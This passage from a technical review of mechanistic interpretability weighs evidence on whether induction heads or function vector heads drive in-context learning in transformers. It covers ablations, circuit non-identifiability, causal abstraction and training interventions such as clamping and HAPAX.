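| Plus the average attention of all first-layer heads to the current and previous tokens | 97% | 76% | 86% | 62% |
| Plus keys and queries that use the last three tokens | 97% | 87% | 91% | 76% |
| The same, with the previous-token head and three other first-layer heads left to run normally | 97% | 98% | 97% | 91% |
| Last three tokens, with those three other heads treated in the queries as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 97% | 91% | 86% |

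The standard circuit recovered only 35% of the loss, and its weakest part was the query. First-layer heads have already changed what is in the residual stream at the current position, so an induction head looks for more than the current token and seems to use the preceding tokens too. After "San Francisco", for instance, a head that matches both words can ignore an earlier mention of Francisco Franco.

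The last two rows concern three first-layer heads that attend to every earlier copy of the current token. In the first layer, every copy supplies the same vector, so attending to them all has almost the same effect as attending only to the current position. The earlier hypotheses did worse because averaging the heads' attention over many texts hides this.

In every row, the combined figure is within about two percentage points of the product of the other three, so the errors in the three inputs seem to compound. An explanation can therefore be poor as a whole even when each part looks fairly good.

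A higher score doesn't always mean a better explanation. The 91% hypothesis leaves the normal computation of four heads intact, so it contains fewer claims than the 86% one. A hypothesis that treated every path as relevant would recover 100% without explaining anything.

The path-patching test by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave the standard circuit a somewhat lower score in a similar model. Their measure is stricter in one respect, because it counts every change in the loss on each token, while causal scrubbing compares average losses, in which decreases on some tokens can offset increases on others. The four steps may still happen, but both results show that the standard circuit accounts for only about a third of what these heads contribute on ordinary text, even in a two-layer model.

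### Several explanations can pass the same tests

If an explanation does pass, it may still have rivals that pass equally well. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if the data can't determine its value, however much of it there is. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, apply the idea to mechanistic explanations. Their argument runs as follows:

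1. A mechanistic explanation names an algorithm and the part of the network that carries it out.
2. Researchers accept an explanation if it passes certain tests. Either a circuit reproduces the model's outputs and its parts have a consistent interpretation, or an algorithm and the network respond alike to matching interventions.
3. Two explanations of the same behaviour at the same level of detail conflict if they name different algorithms or different parts of the network.
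4. Many conflicting explanations can pass these tests perfectly.
5. Passing the tests therefore doesn't show that an explanation is the only correct one.

The evidence for premise 4 comes from networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR by checking "either but not both", or by combining checks for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that gave perfect answers, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. When they started from two candidate algorithms instead, they found 159 perfect ways to locate them in the network, with at least one for each algorithm.

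Premise 3 is open to challenge, because two circuits can contain different connections without working differently. Makou and colleagues extracted circuits for their copying task using words of different frequencies. In Pythia 1.4B, circuits from different frequency bands shared only 37% of the connections that appeared in either. But connections found in only one band helped almost as much on the others, and in the four larger models the connections common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The links between previous-token and induction heads were among the most consistent. As a check, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules that depended on different components, and their method detected the difference.

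This reply covers differences in location but not in algorithm. Another reply is that XOR is an unusually weak test, since it has only four possible inputs. Training a network on more logic functions at once reduced the number of valid explanations, up to about four functions. But the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Language models are larger and do far more things, so we can't tell from these trends how many valid explanations to expect for them.

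Méloux and colleagues also consider accepting that an explanation may not be unique, since it may still be useful if it predicts what a model will do and allows people to control it. Choosing the simplest explanation isn't enough to get a unique one, because several were equally simple in their experiments. New kinds of test can help more. Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, removing the main head distinguishes Gong's irrelevant head from the dormant backup.

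### Causal abstraction and the choice of mapping

Causal abstraction makes precise what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Suppose the algorithm for the capitals prompt first determines the relation ("capital of") and the country ("Egypt"), then looks up the answer. Replacing the relation with "continent of" should change the answer to "Africa". To test this, the researcher proposes where the network stores the relation, copies the activations at that location from a continents prompt into the run on the capitals prompt, and checks whether the model now answers "Africa". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

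A variable may be spread over many units, so researchers often train a mapping that converts the activations into new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates, and convert back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the mapping can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. They assume that:

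- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- no layer loses information about the input;
- some activation at each layer can produce any desired output;
- the network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, the first three assumptions let the mapping work like a lookup table. It can identify the original input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would output, and write back activations that produce that output. The mapping then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

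Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice, even when the network can't do the task. On the names task, their most flexible mappings reached 100% accuracy in untrained Pythia models. Linear mappings came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model.

One reply is therefore to allow only linear mappings. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that researchers had found no pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although they had found small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that do. Sutter and colleagues find the restriction intuitive but can't justify it formally. Even linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. Another safeguard is to test the mappings on new material. The flexible mappings did poorly when the test prompts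 used different names from the training prompts. A researcher can also run the same search on an untrained network and distrust any method that succeeds there.

The theorem is less of a concern for most of the head studies described so far, because they replace a head's whole output and so use no trained mapping that could itself account for the result. Their results may still fit several sets of heads, or several descriptions of one head.

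### How much circuits vary with the data

Even a well-defined circuit may be hard to find from a limited set of prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeated a popular automated search on 100 random resamples of the same prompts, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average over three tasks was 0.561. At that level, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72.

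Part of the variation comes from the model. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half the mean effect, even when the effect was calculated exactly. With the faster approximation that most searches use, the standard deviation exceeded the mean. Choices of method also mattered. For one task in the instruction-tuned Llama, changing how the search combined scores and which replacement activations it used gave results whose overlap with the original results was only 0.086.

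Méloux, Portet and Peyrard found that rewording the prompts gave more stable circuits (0.799) than resampling them. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found that the circuits for individual prompts on subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small fell into two groups according to sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. This seems to contradict the first result, but the two can both be right, because Méloux, Portet and Peyrard did not reword the prompts for that task and they compared circuits averaged over many prompts.

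Unstable circuits don't prove non-identifiability, because better methods or more data might reduce the variation. A new scoring method from Wu, Tonin and Cevher produced circuits at least as stable as those from the usual method, and often more stable. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resamples.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a mathematical guarantee instead. They delete each example from the dataset with probability $p$, run the circuit search on what is left, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component enters the certified circuit only if they can be confident that its chance of selection exceeds a threshold $\tau$. With 99.9% confidence, the decision to include it would then be the same for any dataset that differs by at most $r$ added, removed or replaced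 examples:

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

Their standard setting for images, $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.6$, gives $r = 1$, so the guarantee covers a single edit. Deleting 90% of the examples each time would raise $r$ to 5 but leave the search with much less data.

Most of the evidence comes from image models. In one of these models, certified circuits reached 95% accuracy on the standard test images with about half as many components as ordinary circuits, which reached 83%. Anani and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small on two versions of the names task and on choosing a later year. On these tasks, certified circuits matched the perfect accuracy of ordinary circuits with 38 to 75% fewer connections. Anani and colleagues did not test few-shot learning or induction.

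The certificate guarantees stability, not correctness. If a search method reliably picked the same irrelevant head, that head would receive a certificate too.

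## The dispute over induction heads and function vector heads

A model that answers "Cairo" to the capitals prompt might depend on heads that match and copy, on heads that write an instruction such as "give the capital", or on both. Researchers have tested this since 2022, mainly by ablation, and have reached opposite conclusions. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they counted as ICL and which heads they ablated together.

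### Six arguments for induction heads

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and trained each only once. Six were full-scale models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters, and the other 28 had at most six layers. They give six arguments that induction heads produce most ICL, by which they mean the token-loss difference, and they grade each argument separately for three groups of models:

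| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads form just as ICL sharply improves | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| An architecture that makes induction heads easier to form also brings ICL forward | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Removing induction heads greatly reduces ICL | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | – |
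| Some induction heads also translate or match abstract patterns | – | – | Plausibility |
| The known mechanism of induction heads should produce ICL | Weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| Small and large models look alike on all the measurements | – | – | Analogy |

The argument from timing covers the most models. In every model with more than one layer, the token-loss difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 in a short window early in training, and induction heads appeared in the same window. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, never developed much ICL. Olsson and colleagues point out that both changes could have a common cause. If models learn to combine heads across layers during this window, other mechanisms might appear at the same time as induction heads.

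Their ablations are stronger evidence, but cover only small models, with at most 72 heads each. They removed heads more than 50,000 times. The total is this high because they repeated the ablations at up to 200 points in training. In attention-only models, almost all ICL seemed to come from induction heads. Models with MLPs are harder to interpret, because an MLP might work with either of two heads, in which case removing only one would have no visible effect. They also could not explain some exceptions. In a six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head had the opposite effect to removing the others. In a six-layer attention-only model, removing a head that was not an induction head had much the same effect as undoing the early change in training.

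The examples of abstract matching come closest to few-shot learning. Olsson and colleagues gave their 13-billion-parameter model lines like these, where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit:

> May lemon: 1, blue horse: 2, April goat: 0, red plum: 3, June pear:

One head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category, even when another line shared a word with the current one. The same head scored 0.94 for prefix matching and 0.69 for copying on random tokens, so it meets the definition of an induction head. One head can therefore do both literal and abstract matching. But the study included no ablations in its full-scale models, so it doesn't show that the model needs this head for abstract matching.

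### The argument from continuity

The claim about large models therefore depends heavily on the last argument in the table. Large and small models go through the same early change, gain about the same amount of ICL and form induction heads. If the mechanism changed at some point between small and large models, Olsson and colleagues would expect at least one of their measurements to show it, and none does.

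One answer is that these measurements would hardly detect a change in mechanism. Given examples, the largest models can do many tasks that a two-layer model can't, yet the token-loss difference is about the same in both. Since this measure misses the difference in ability, it could easily miss a difference in mechanism too. Prefix-matching scores show that large models have induction heads, but not how much those heads contribute to in-context learning.

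Olsson and colleagues also consider their case stronger for the early change, which takes up only 1 or 2% of training in large models, than for the finished model. In their view, the best alternative explanation is that large models have more heads, and so more room for other mechanisms that combine heads across layers, which could together contribute more to ICL than induction heads do. FV heads, which nobody had described yet, are an obvious candidate, but in the Pythia models they emerge well after induction heads.

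### Removing induction heads from larger models

Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova supplied some of the missing ablations in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. They used Llama 3 8B and InternLM2-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model, and measured few-shot accuracy. In one task, the model labels a string of letters "Foo" if it repeats a pair, like X H X H, and "Bar" if it is random. In another, it has to tell fruit–animal pairs from furniture–profession pairs. Guessing would give 50%. The table shows accuracy with ten examples, before and after they replaced the outputs of some heads with averages:

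| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% of induction heads removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, letters | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3, word pairs | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| InternLM2, letters | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| InternLM2, word pairs | 95.6% | 90.0% | 94.6% | 89.1% | 96.3% |

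In Llama 3, 1% of the 1,024 heads is about ten, and removing them lowered performance by up to 31.6 percentage points. The random heads came from the same layers.

Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none on ordinary language tasks. When Llama 3 had to judge whether sentences were subjective, removing the top 1% of induction heads reduced this gain by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. When it had to judge the sentiment of film reviews, the reduction was 113%, so the model did worse with examples than without. On nearly all the tasks, accuracy with examples fell further than accuracy without them, which suggests the damage was specific to ICL. A hate-speech task in Llama 3 was an exception.

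Crosbie and Shutova also tried blocking heads from attending to the tokens that an induction head should attend to, such as the labels of earlier examples, rather than removing the heads entirely. In Llama 3 this generally did somewhat less damage than removing the same heads, and in InternLM2 it often did more. They conclude that these heads work by a fuzzy form of induction. However, FV heads also attend mainly to the answers in the examples, so blocking that attention would disable them too. Crosbie and Shutova selected heads by prefix matching alone and did not measure FV scores. They also state that their experiments can't show whether other mechanisms contribute.

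*Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (Bansal et al., 2023) provides indirect evidence from an even larger model, OPT-66B. According to Crosbie and Shutova, Bansal and colleagues could remove up to 70% of the model's attention heads with little loss of accuracy. Mostly the same heads mattered across tasks and numbers of examples, and they partly overlapped with the heads that scored high on prefix matching. But Bansal and colleagues did not remove induction heads as a group, so the overlap is only a correlation. The important heads could matter because of something else they do.

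### A direct comparison with FV heads

Yin and Steinhardt tested induction heads and FV heads in the same 12 models: seven Pythia models, the smallest with 70 million parameters, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They removed between 1 and 20% of each model's heads, in order of either induction score or FV score, and measured accuracy with ten examples in the prompt, on tasks they had not used to find FV heads. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average over their task prompts. Their findings held when they used zeros or another head's output instead.

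Removing function vector heads did more damage than removing induction heads, especially in larger models. Removing induction heads still did more damage than removing random heads. The effects of removing function vector heads and induction heads converged as more heads were removed.

This convergence could simply mean that the two sets had more and more heads in common. Because the two scores are correlated, anyone who removes the top 10% of induction heads will remove many of the best FV heads as well. To separate them, Yin and Steinhardt used what they call exclusion:

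1. Rank all heads by induction score and by FV score, and mark the top 2% in each ranking.
2. To remove $n$ induction heads, go down the induction ranking but skip the marked FV heads.
3. To remove $n$ FV heads, go down the FV ranking but skip the marked induction heads.
4. Compare the resulting accuracy with that of the intact model and of a model without $n$ random heads.

Pythia 6.9B has 1,024 heads, so removing 10% with exclusion means removing 102 heads with high induction scores and leaving the 20 strongest FV heads intact.

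When heads that do both jobs were excluded, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters harmed few-shot learning about as much as removing random heads. Removing function vector (FV) heads still did a lot of harm. The difference between the effects of removing FV heads and induction heads grew with model size, from little difference in the 70-million-parameter model. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that FV heads drive few-shot learning, and that earlier studies credited induction heads with the effects of heads that do both jobs.

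The token-loss difference showed the opposite pattern in models with 345 million parameters or more. Removing induction heads reduced it more than removing FV heads did, although this gap shrank as model size increased. In the smallest models, removing either kind had little more effect than removing random heads. Yin and Steinhardt attribute their different conclusion from Olsson and colleagues mainly to the choice of measure. The two sets of ablations are compatible, because Olsson and colleagues measured the token-loss difference in small models, while Yin and Steinhardt mainly measured few-shot accuracy in larger ones.

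The conflict with Crosbie and Shutova is harder to resolve, because they also measured few-shot accuracy. In seven of Yin and Steinhardt's models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function vector score don't overlap, so excluding shared heads wouldn't change which heads are removed at 1 or 2%. If Llama 3 resembles those seven models, shared heads can't explain why removing ten induction heads lowered accuracy by 31.6 points. The tasks may explain more, because Crosbie and Shutova's labels, "Foo" and "Bar", are always in the prompt, so a head can produce the answer by finding and copying the right label. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks require the model to supply the answer from its weights.

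### Why the two measures disagree

In 2026, Kapl and colleagues repeated the exclusion design on three models based on a 3-billion-parameter design and trained on the same text: an ordinary transformer, a looped one, and one that had grown during training by duplicating its layers. In all three, removing FV heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while the reverse was true for the token-loss difference. The looped and grown models depended more on induction heads than the ordinary one did, so the relative importance of the two kinds of head can vary even among models of similar depth.

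They also measured the loss at each position in a text after removing 9% of the heads. Without FV heads, predictions got worse early in the text, and the damage then levelled off. Without induction heads, the damage kept growing with position. In the ordinary model, removing FV heads still did more harm late in the text than removing induction heads. The token-loss difference hides this, as these invented figures show:

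| Heads removed | Rise in loss at token 50 | Rise in loss at token 500 | Change in token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FV heads | 0.20 | 0.22 | −0.02 |
| Induction heads | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.10 |

The induction heads matter five times as much as the FV heads by the measure in the last column, but the model predicts the 500th token worse without the FV heads. So Yin and Steinhardt's result doesn't mean that FV heads are unimportant for ordinary text. FV heads seem to help throughout a text, while induction heads help more as the preceding text gets longer.

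### Weaknesses of the comparison

The test favours FV heads because they are ranked by their effect on answers to prompts with ten worked examples, and the test uses the same kind of prompt. Testing on different tasks prevents the ranking from fitting particular tasks, but it can still fit this kind of prompt. Induction heads are ranked by where they attend on random tokens, whether or not their output helps. Heads chosen for their effect will usually have a larger effect in the test than heads chosen for their attention pattern. A fairer comparison would also rank induction heads by an effect, such as how much each head's output improves copying.

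Choosing heads without regard to their effect creates another problem, because some heads work against the right answer. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, tested Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters on prompts like this one, where A means that the two numbers add up to more than 7:

> 4,6,A 2,1,B 7,3,

Among the heads that respond to the examples' labels, Wang identified "writers", which support the right label, and "cancellers", which suppress it. In the smallest model, removing eight writers reduced the right label's lead by 0.25 nats, and removing six cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing all fourteen left the lead unchanged on average, so an experiment that removed only the whole group would have missed both effects.

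Wang did not select these heads by the usual FV score, and the smallest model could barely do the task, getting only 54.6% of these two-way choices right. The cancellation could still matter for Yin and Steinhardt's null result. Şahin and colleagues found that some heads with high prefix-matching scores lower the probability of the right token, so a large group of "induction heads" may include some that raise this probability and others that lower it, partly offsetting each other.

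The random controls raise a further doubt, because Yin and Steinhardt describe them only as randomly sampled heads. Unless the sampling also excluded the top FV heads, a random 20% of a model's heads would include about a fifth of them, while the induction set included none. Equal damage from the two sets would then mean that ablating the induction heads did more harm than ablating comparable heads without high FV scores.

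Exclusion also means that any contribution from shared heads automatically counts as evidence for FV heads. For example, a head might find the right examples by induction and then write the task into the residual stream. If its FV score is in the top 2%, it stays in place when the induction heads are removed. The result therefore supports a narrower claim, that a large model can do without its other induction heads as long as its best FV heads are intact.

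Self-repair could produce the same result. The spared FV heads, or others further down the ranking, might take over work that the induction heads do in the normal run. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* found such apparent redundancy for literal copying in six models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. Removing up to 20% of the heads at once makes it less likely that other strong induction heads act as backups, but it leaves the excluded heads intact. Gong and colleagues' search for backups could test this if it removed the FV heads first.

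The evidence that FV heads matter still holds despite these objections. Removing FV heads did substantial damage even when the strongest induction heads were intact, so those induction heads could not make up for the loss. The claim that induction heads contribute almost nothing to few-shot learning in large models is much less secure. The explanation in terms of scale is also much less secure, because FV scores showed no clear trend with model size and were very low in Llama 2 7B, the largest model tested.

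### Later ablations of induction heads

On pattern-continuation tasks, induction heads still matter in models with more than a billion parameters. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) zeroed all the induction heads in three models that were predicting artificial token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the one with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. The study did not exclude FV heads from the ablation, so it can't establish whether the drop came from losing induction heads or FV heads, but it shows that Yin and Steinhardt's null result doesn't extend to every kind of ICL.

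Sabry and Belz also found that, in models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt ICL more than removing matched random heads. This result is consistent with both sides of the dispute, because Yin and Steinhardt found the same without exclusion, and their null result with exclusion applies only to larger models.

Removing a single head gives much less consistent results. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, zeroed the strongest induction head in each of eight small models and measured how well the model could still complete a copied sequence. All eight heads had induction scores above 0.86. Zeroing them did significantly more damage than removing random heads in only three models, OPT-125M, Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M. Even those three results are weak evidence, because with 24 random heads for comparison the smallest possible p-value is 0.04, so no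 result could have stayed significant after correcting for eight tests.

Removing the MLP in the same layer did at least as much damage as removing the head. In Pythia 70M, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head. This doesn't show that the MLP performs induction, because an MLP is a far larger component than one head, and later layers may depend on it for many things besides copying. It does show that any comparison between only two kinds of attention head leaves out other components the model needs.

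### One mechanism or two?

Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures about how the two kinds of head are related. One is that induction heads are an early version of FV heads, and that some turn into FV heads during training. This conjecture fits their finding that many FV heads had high induction scores earlier in training, while they never saw the reverse. It doesn't explain the FV heads whose induction scores were low throughout.

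The other conjecture is that FV heads combine induction with some further mechanism, which would explain why the two scores are correlated. Yin and Steinhardt object that removing FV heads without significant induction scores still does a lot of damage, which shouldn't happen if FV heads depend on induction. But they spared only heads in the top 2% by induction score. An FV head that scored higher than 95% of heads would still be removed, so their experiment did not isolate FV heads that do no induction. A head at that rank might not do much induction in absolute terms, though, since only about 3% of heads in Llama 3 8B have prefix-matching scores of 0.3 or more, according to Crosbie and Shutova.

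Symbolic induction heads, which continue an abstract pattern instead of a literal sequence, might connect induction heads and FV heads. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) cites an earlier finding that they largely overlap with FV heads (r = 0.82). The study tested the connection in Google's Gemma 2 2B, using the patterns ABA and ABB. It extracted a function vector for each pattern and added it to prompts without examples, which raised accuracy from 1% to 86% on ABA and from 11% to 89% on ABB. If the vector carries what the symbolic induction heads normally write, the model should no longer need those heads. With the vector added, removing seven of them left accuracy on ABB at 89% but lowered it to 65% on ABA.

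This result partly supports the idea that function vectors carry the output of symbolic induction. A vector that conveyed the rule in some other way could also make the heads unnecessary. The study also multiplied its vectors by 25 before adding them, which may have put the model in an abnormal state. Random vectors of the same size reduced accuracy to 0.5%, so size alone doesn't explain the improvement. Removing nine other heads, which read out the answer once the rule is known, cut accuracy to 13% on ABA and 29% on ABB. The function vector therefore supplies the rule, but the model needs other heads to apply it.

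Other heads can carry a task without appearing among the top FV heads. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examined prompts in which every sum is one too high:

> 1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=

The model should answer 7. The study identified a group of heads that appear to infer the "+1" from the examples and each write a different part of it into the residual stream. This closely resembles what FV heads are supposed to do, and the circuit has the same structure as ordinary induction. Yet Todd and colleagues' method for finding FV heads picked out none of these heads. An ablation that removes only the standard induction heads and FV heads would miss them.

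## Experiments that change training instead of the finished model

Ablation identifies the heads that a finished model depends on, which may not be the heads it needed in order to learn the ability. A model might learn to copy first, build few-shot learning on top of its copying heads and later stop using them, so that removing them at the end of training does no harm. Another model might depend heavily on its copying heads even though it would have learned the same tasks some other way if those heads had never formed. To find out whether a model needed certain heads for learning, researchers have to change the training run and see whether the ability still develops.

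Şahin and colleagues cite an example of such a prerequisite from an earlier study of models that learn by filling in missing words. An attention pattern that follows sentence structure appeared suddenly in those models, and they needed it to learn grammar later.

### The order in which heads and abilities appear

Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads and ICL appear together early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. No scheduled change in the training settings coincided with this window, and small models trained on a different dataset went through the same change. On the opening of a Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" after the name had already occurred. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. New induction heads would produce both effects. For the large models, however,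 the timing of induction heads and ICL is imprecise because the study had only about 15 snapshots of training.

Yin and Steinhardt tracked heads across eight checkpoints in each of seven Pythia models. Induction scores rose sharply near step 1,000 of 143,000 (each step covers about 2 million tokens), while FV scores began to rise only around step 16,000 and kept rising until the end of training. Many of the eventual FV heads had early induction scores as high as those of dedicated induction heads and lost them as their FV scores grew, but no head went from a high FV score to a high induction score. Kapl and colleagues also found that FV heads emerged later than induction heads in their 3-billion-parameter models.

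Induction heads appear before function vector (FV) heads in training, which suggests that FV heads grow out of induction heads but doesn't show that they have to. Few-shot accuracy began to improve around step 1,000, long before FV scores rose, so the early gains must have come from something else or from FV heads too weak for the score to detect. A head's FV score also stays low until later layers can use the head's output, so the score could rise late even if the head formed earlier. Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether FV heads still form.

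### Making induction heads easier to form

Olsson and colleagues made an early attempt to change training by altering the architecture. Their "smeared key" design removes the need for a previous-token head, by mixing each position's key with the previous position's key:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own number $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. On the prompt "A B … A", the key at B can now contain information about A even in a one-layer model.

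If induction heads produce most ICL, one-layer models should now acquire it and deeper models should acquire it sooner. If induction heads are only one of several causes, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. The results fitted the first prediction, as one-layer models developed ICL and deeper models developed it earlier than before.

The smeared-key experiment is better evidence than a coincidence in timing, because the researchers manipulated the supposed cause. But smeared keys help any head that uses pairs of neighbouring tokens, not only induction heads. The researchers also measured ICL by the token-loss difference, which mainly reflects copying. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in ICL, and that larger models may also use other mechanisms.

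Kapl and colleagues changed the architecture differently, growing a model from four layers to 36 by repeatedly duplicating some of its layers. Ten of the grown model's 12 strongest induction heads at the end descended from two heads that already performed induction before the first duplication. The grown model ended training with higher induction scores than an ordinary model and answered more school mathematics problems correctly when given examples. The looped model's induction scores ended close to the ordinary model's, despite its larger token-loss difference. Growing and looping change much more than the induction heads, so neither result can be credited to those heads alone.

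### Clamping parts of the circuit

Singh and colleagues intervened more precisely by holding chosen activations at set values from the start of training while the rest of the network learned, a method they call clamping. They used the same two-layer image-labelling model as in their ablations. The labels changed from one sequence to the next, so the model had to find the matching image and copy its label.

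Each of the model's eight second-layer heads could learn the task to near-perfect accuracy when it was the only one switched on during training, but it did so later than the full model. The additional heads therefore speed up learning but are not necessary for it. Removing heads one at a time after training would not have revealed this effect.

Clamping also helped explain why induction heads form so suddenly. Suppose that a model must make the product of three numbers equal 1. Its loss, and the amount by which training pushes $a$ upwards, are:

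$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2, \qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = (1-abc)\,bc$$

If all three numbers start at 0.1, the push on $a$ is only about 0.01. None of them moves much until they have all grown a little, and then the loss drops quickly. If $b$ and $c$ are clamped at 1, the initial push on $a$ is 0.9 and the loss falls smoothly from the start. (Singh and colleagues use vectors, but the principle is the same.)

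They then looked for parts of the induction circuit that behave like $a$, $b$ and $c$. With one induction head and nothing clamped, the sudden drop in loss took about 200,000 training iterations. Giving an earlier head a perfect previous-token attention pattern made little difference. Supplying that head's complete output as well shortened the drop to about 75,000 iterations. When they supplied everything needed to find the matching image, so that the model only had to learn to copy the label, the loss fell smoothly. They conclude that passing on the previous token, matching and copying have to develop together. More image classes slowed the learning of matching, more labels slowed the learning of copying, and either change delayed the whole circuit.

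These experiments explain how induction heads form. They can't establish whether a language model needs induction heads to learn other tasks, because their task had only one general solution, which was matching and copying.

### Training without a reward for copying

Researchers can also influence which heads form by changing the training data. In *Patterning* (2026), George Wang and Daniel Murfet changed how much weight some tokens had in training a small language model, and could speed up, delay or prevent the formation of its induction circuit. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024) studied ICL itself, but started from models that were already trained because training from scratch was too expensive. It found pairs of parallel phrases in the training text, replaced the last token of the second phrase with a random one, and continued training. This tests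 whether a model can unlearn ICL, but not whether ICL would have developed without those phrases.

Şahin and colleagues did train from scratch when they left copyable tokens out of the training loss. They call this method HAPAX, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The exact rule leaves out a token $x_j$ if it and the token before it have already occurred together in the context:

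$$(x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \quad \text{for some } i < j$$

In "A B … A B", the model still reads the second B, but the training loss does not include its prediction of that token. This rule excluded 13.2 billion of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss. The 1-billion-parameter model otherwise had the same settings as Pythia.

They removed the incentive to copy because their attempts to suppress induction heads directly had failed. When they penalised the prefix-matching attention pattern, the model still learned to copy random sequences by reading the information from a neighbouring position. When they reset every head whose induction score rose above 0.3, a 160-million-parameter model formed three times as many induction heads as usual.

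This worked, though not completely. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at continuing a repeated random sequence was 66% lower than the normal model's. The HAPAX model also did worse on most extractive tasks. For example, it correctly chose the first of three listed words 19.1% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the normal model.

Leaving out almost a third of the tokens might harm copying regardless of which tokens are left out. Şahin and colleagues therefore trained a third model with the same number of tokens left out at random. After 5,000 steps, it copied random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the normal model and 13.3% for HAPAX. The choice of tokens therefore caused the drop, at least up to step 5,000, when the control run ended.

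#### Abstractive tasks

The table gives both models' average accuracy on the 34 abstractive tasks in per cent, with ordinary prompts and with the right answer kept out of the examples:

| Tasks | Normal, ordinary prompts | HAPAX, ordinary prompts | Normal, answer kept out | HAPAX, answer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and capitalisation (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
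| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Whole sentences (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

On ordinary prompts, HAPAX did significantly better on 13 tasks and significantly worse on nine. When the examples did not contain the answer, it did better on 26 and worse on two. Both models usually did better with five examples than with one, so they made some use of the examples.

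The last two columns probably overstate HAPAX's ability, because its training rule can teach the model to avoid copying as well as removing the reward for it. At every position that still counts towards the loss, any token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token is wrong, so the model can learn to avoid such tokens. This would explain why its overall accuracy rises when the answer is kept out of the examples, which shouldn't make a task easier. The rise is especially clear in a larger HAPAX model with 2.8 billion parameters, which scored 28.8% on sentiment with ordinary prompts and 86.7% when the examples contained only wrong answers. A model that avoids labels it has already seen would do well on the second test without judging sentiment.

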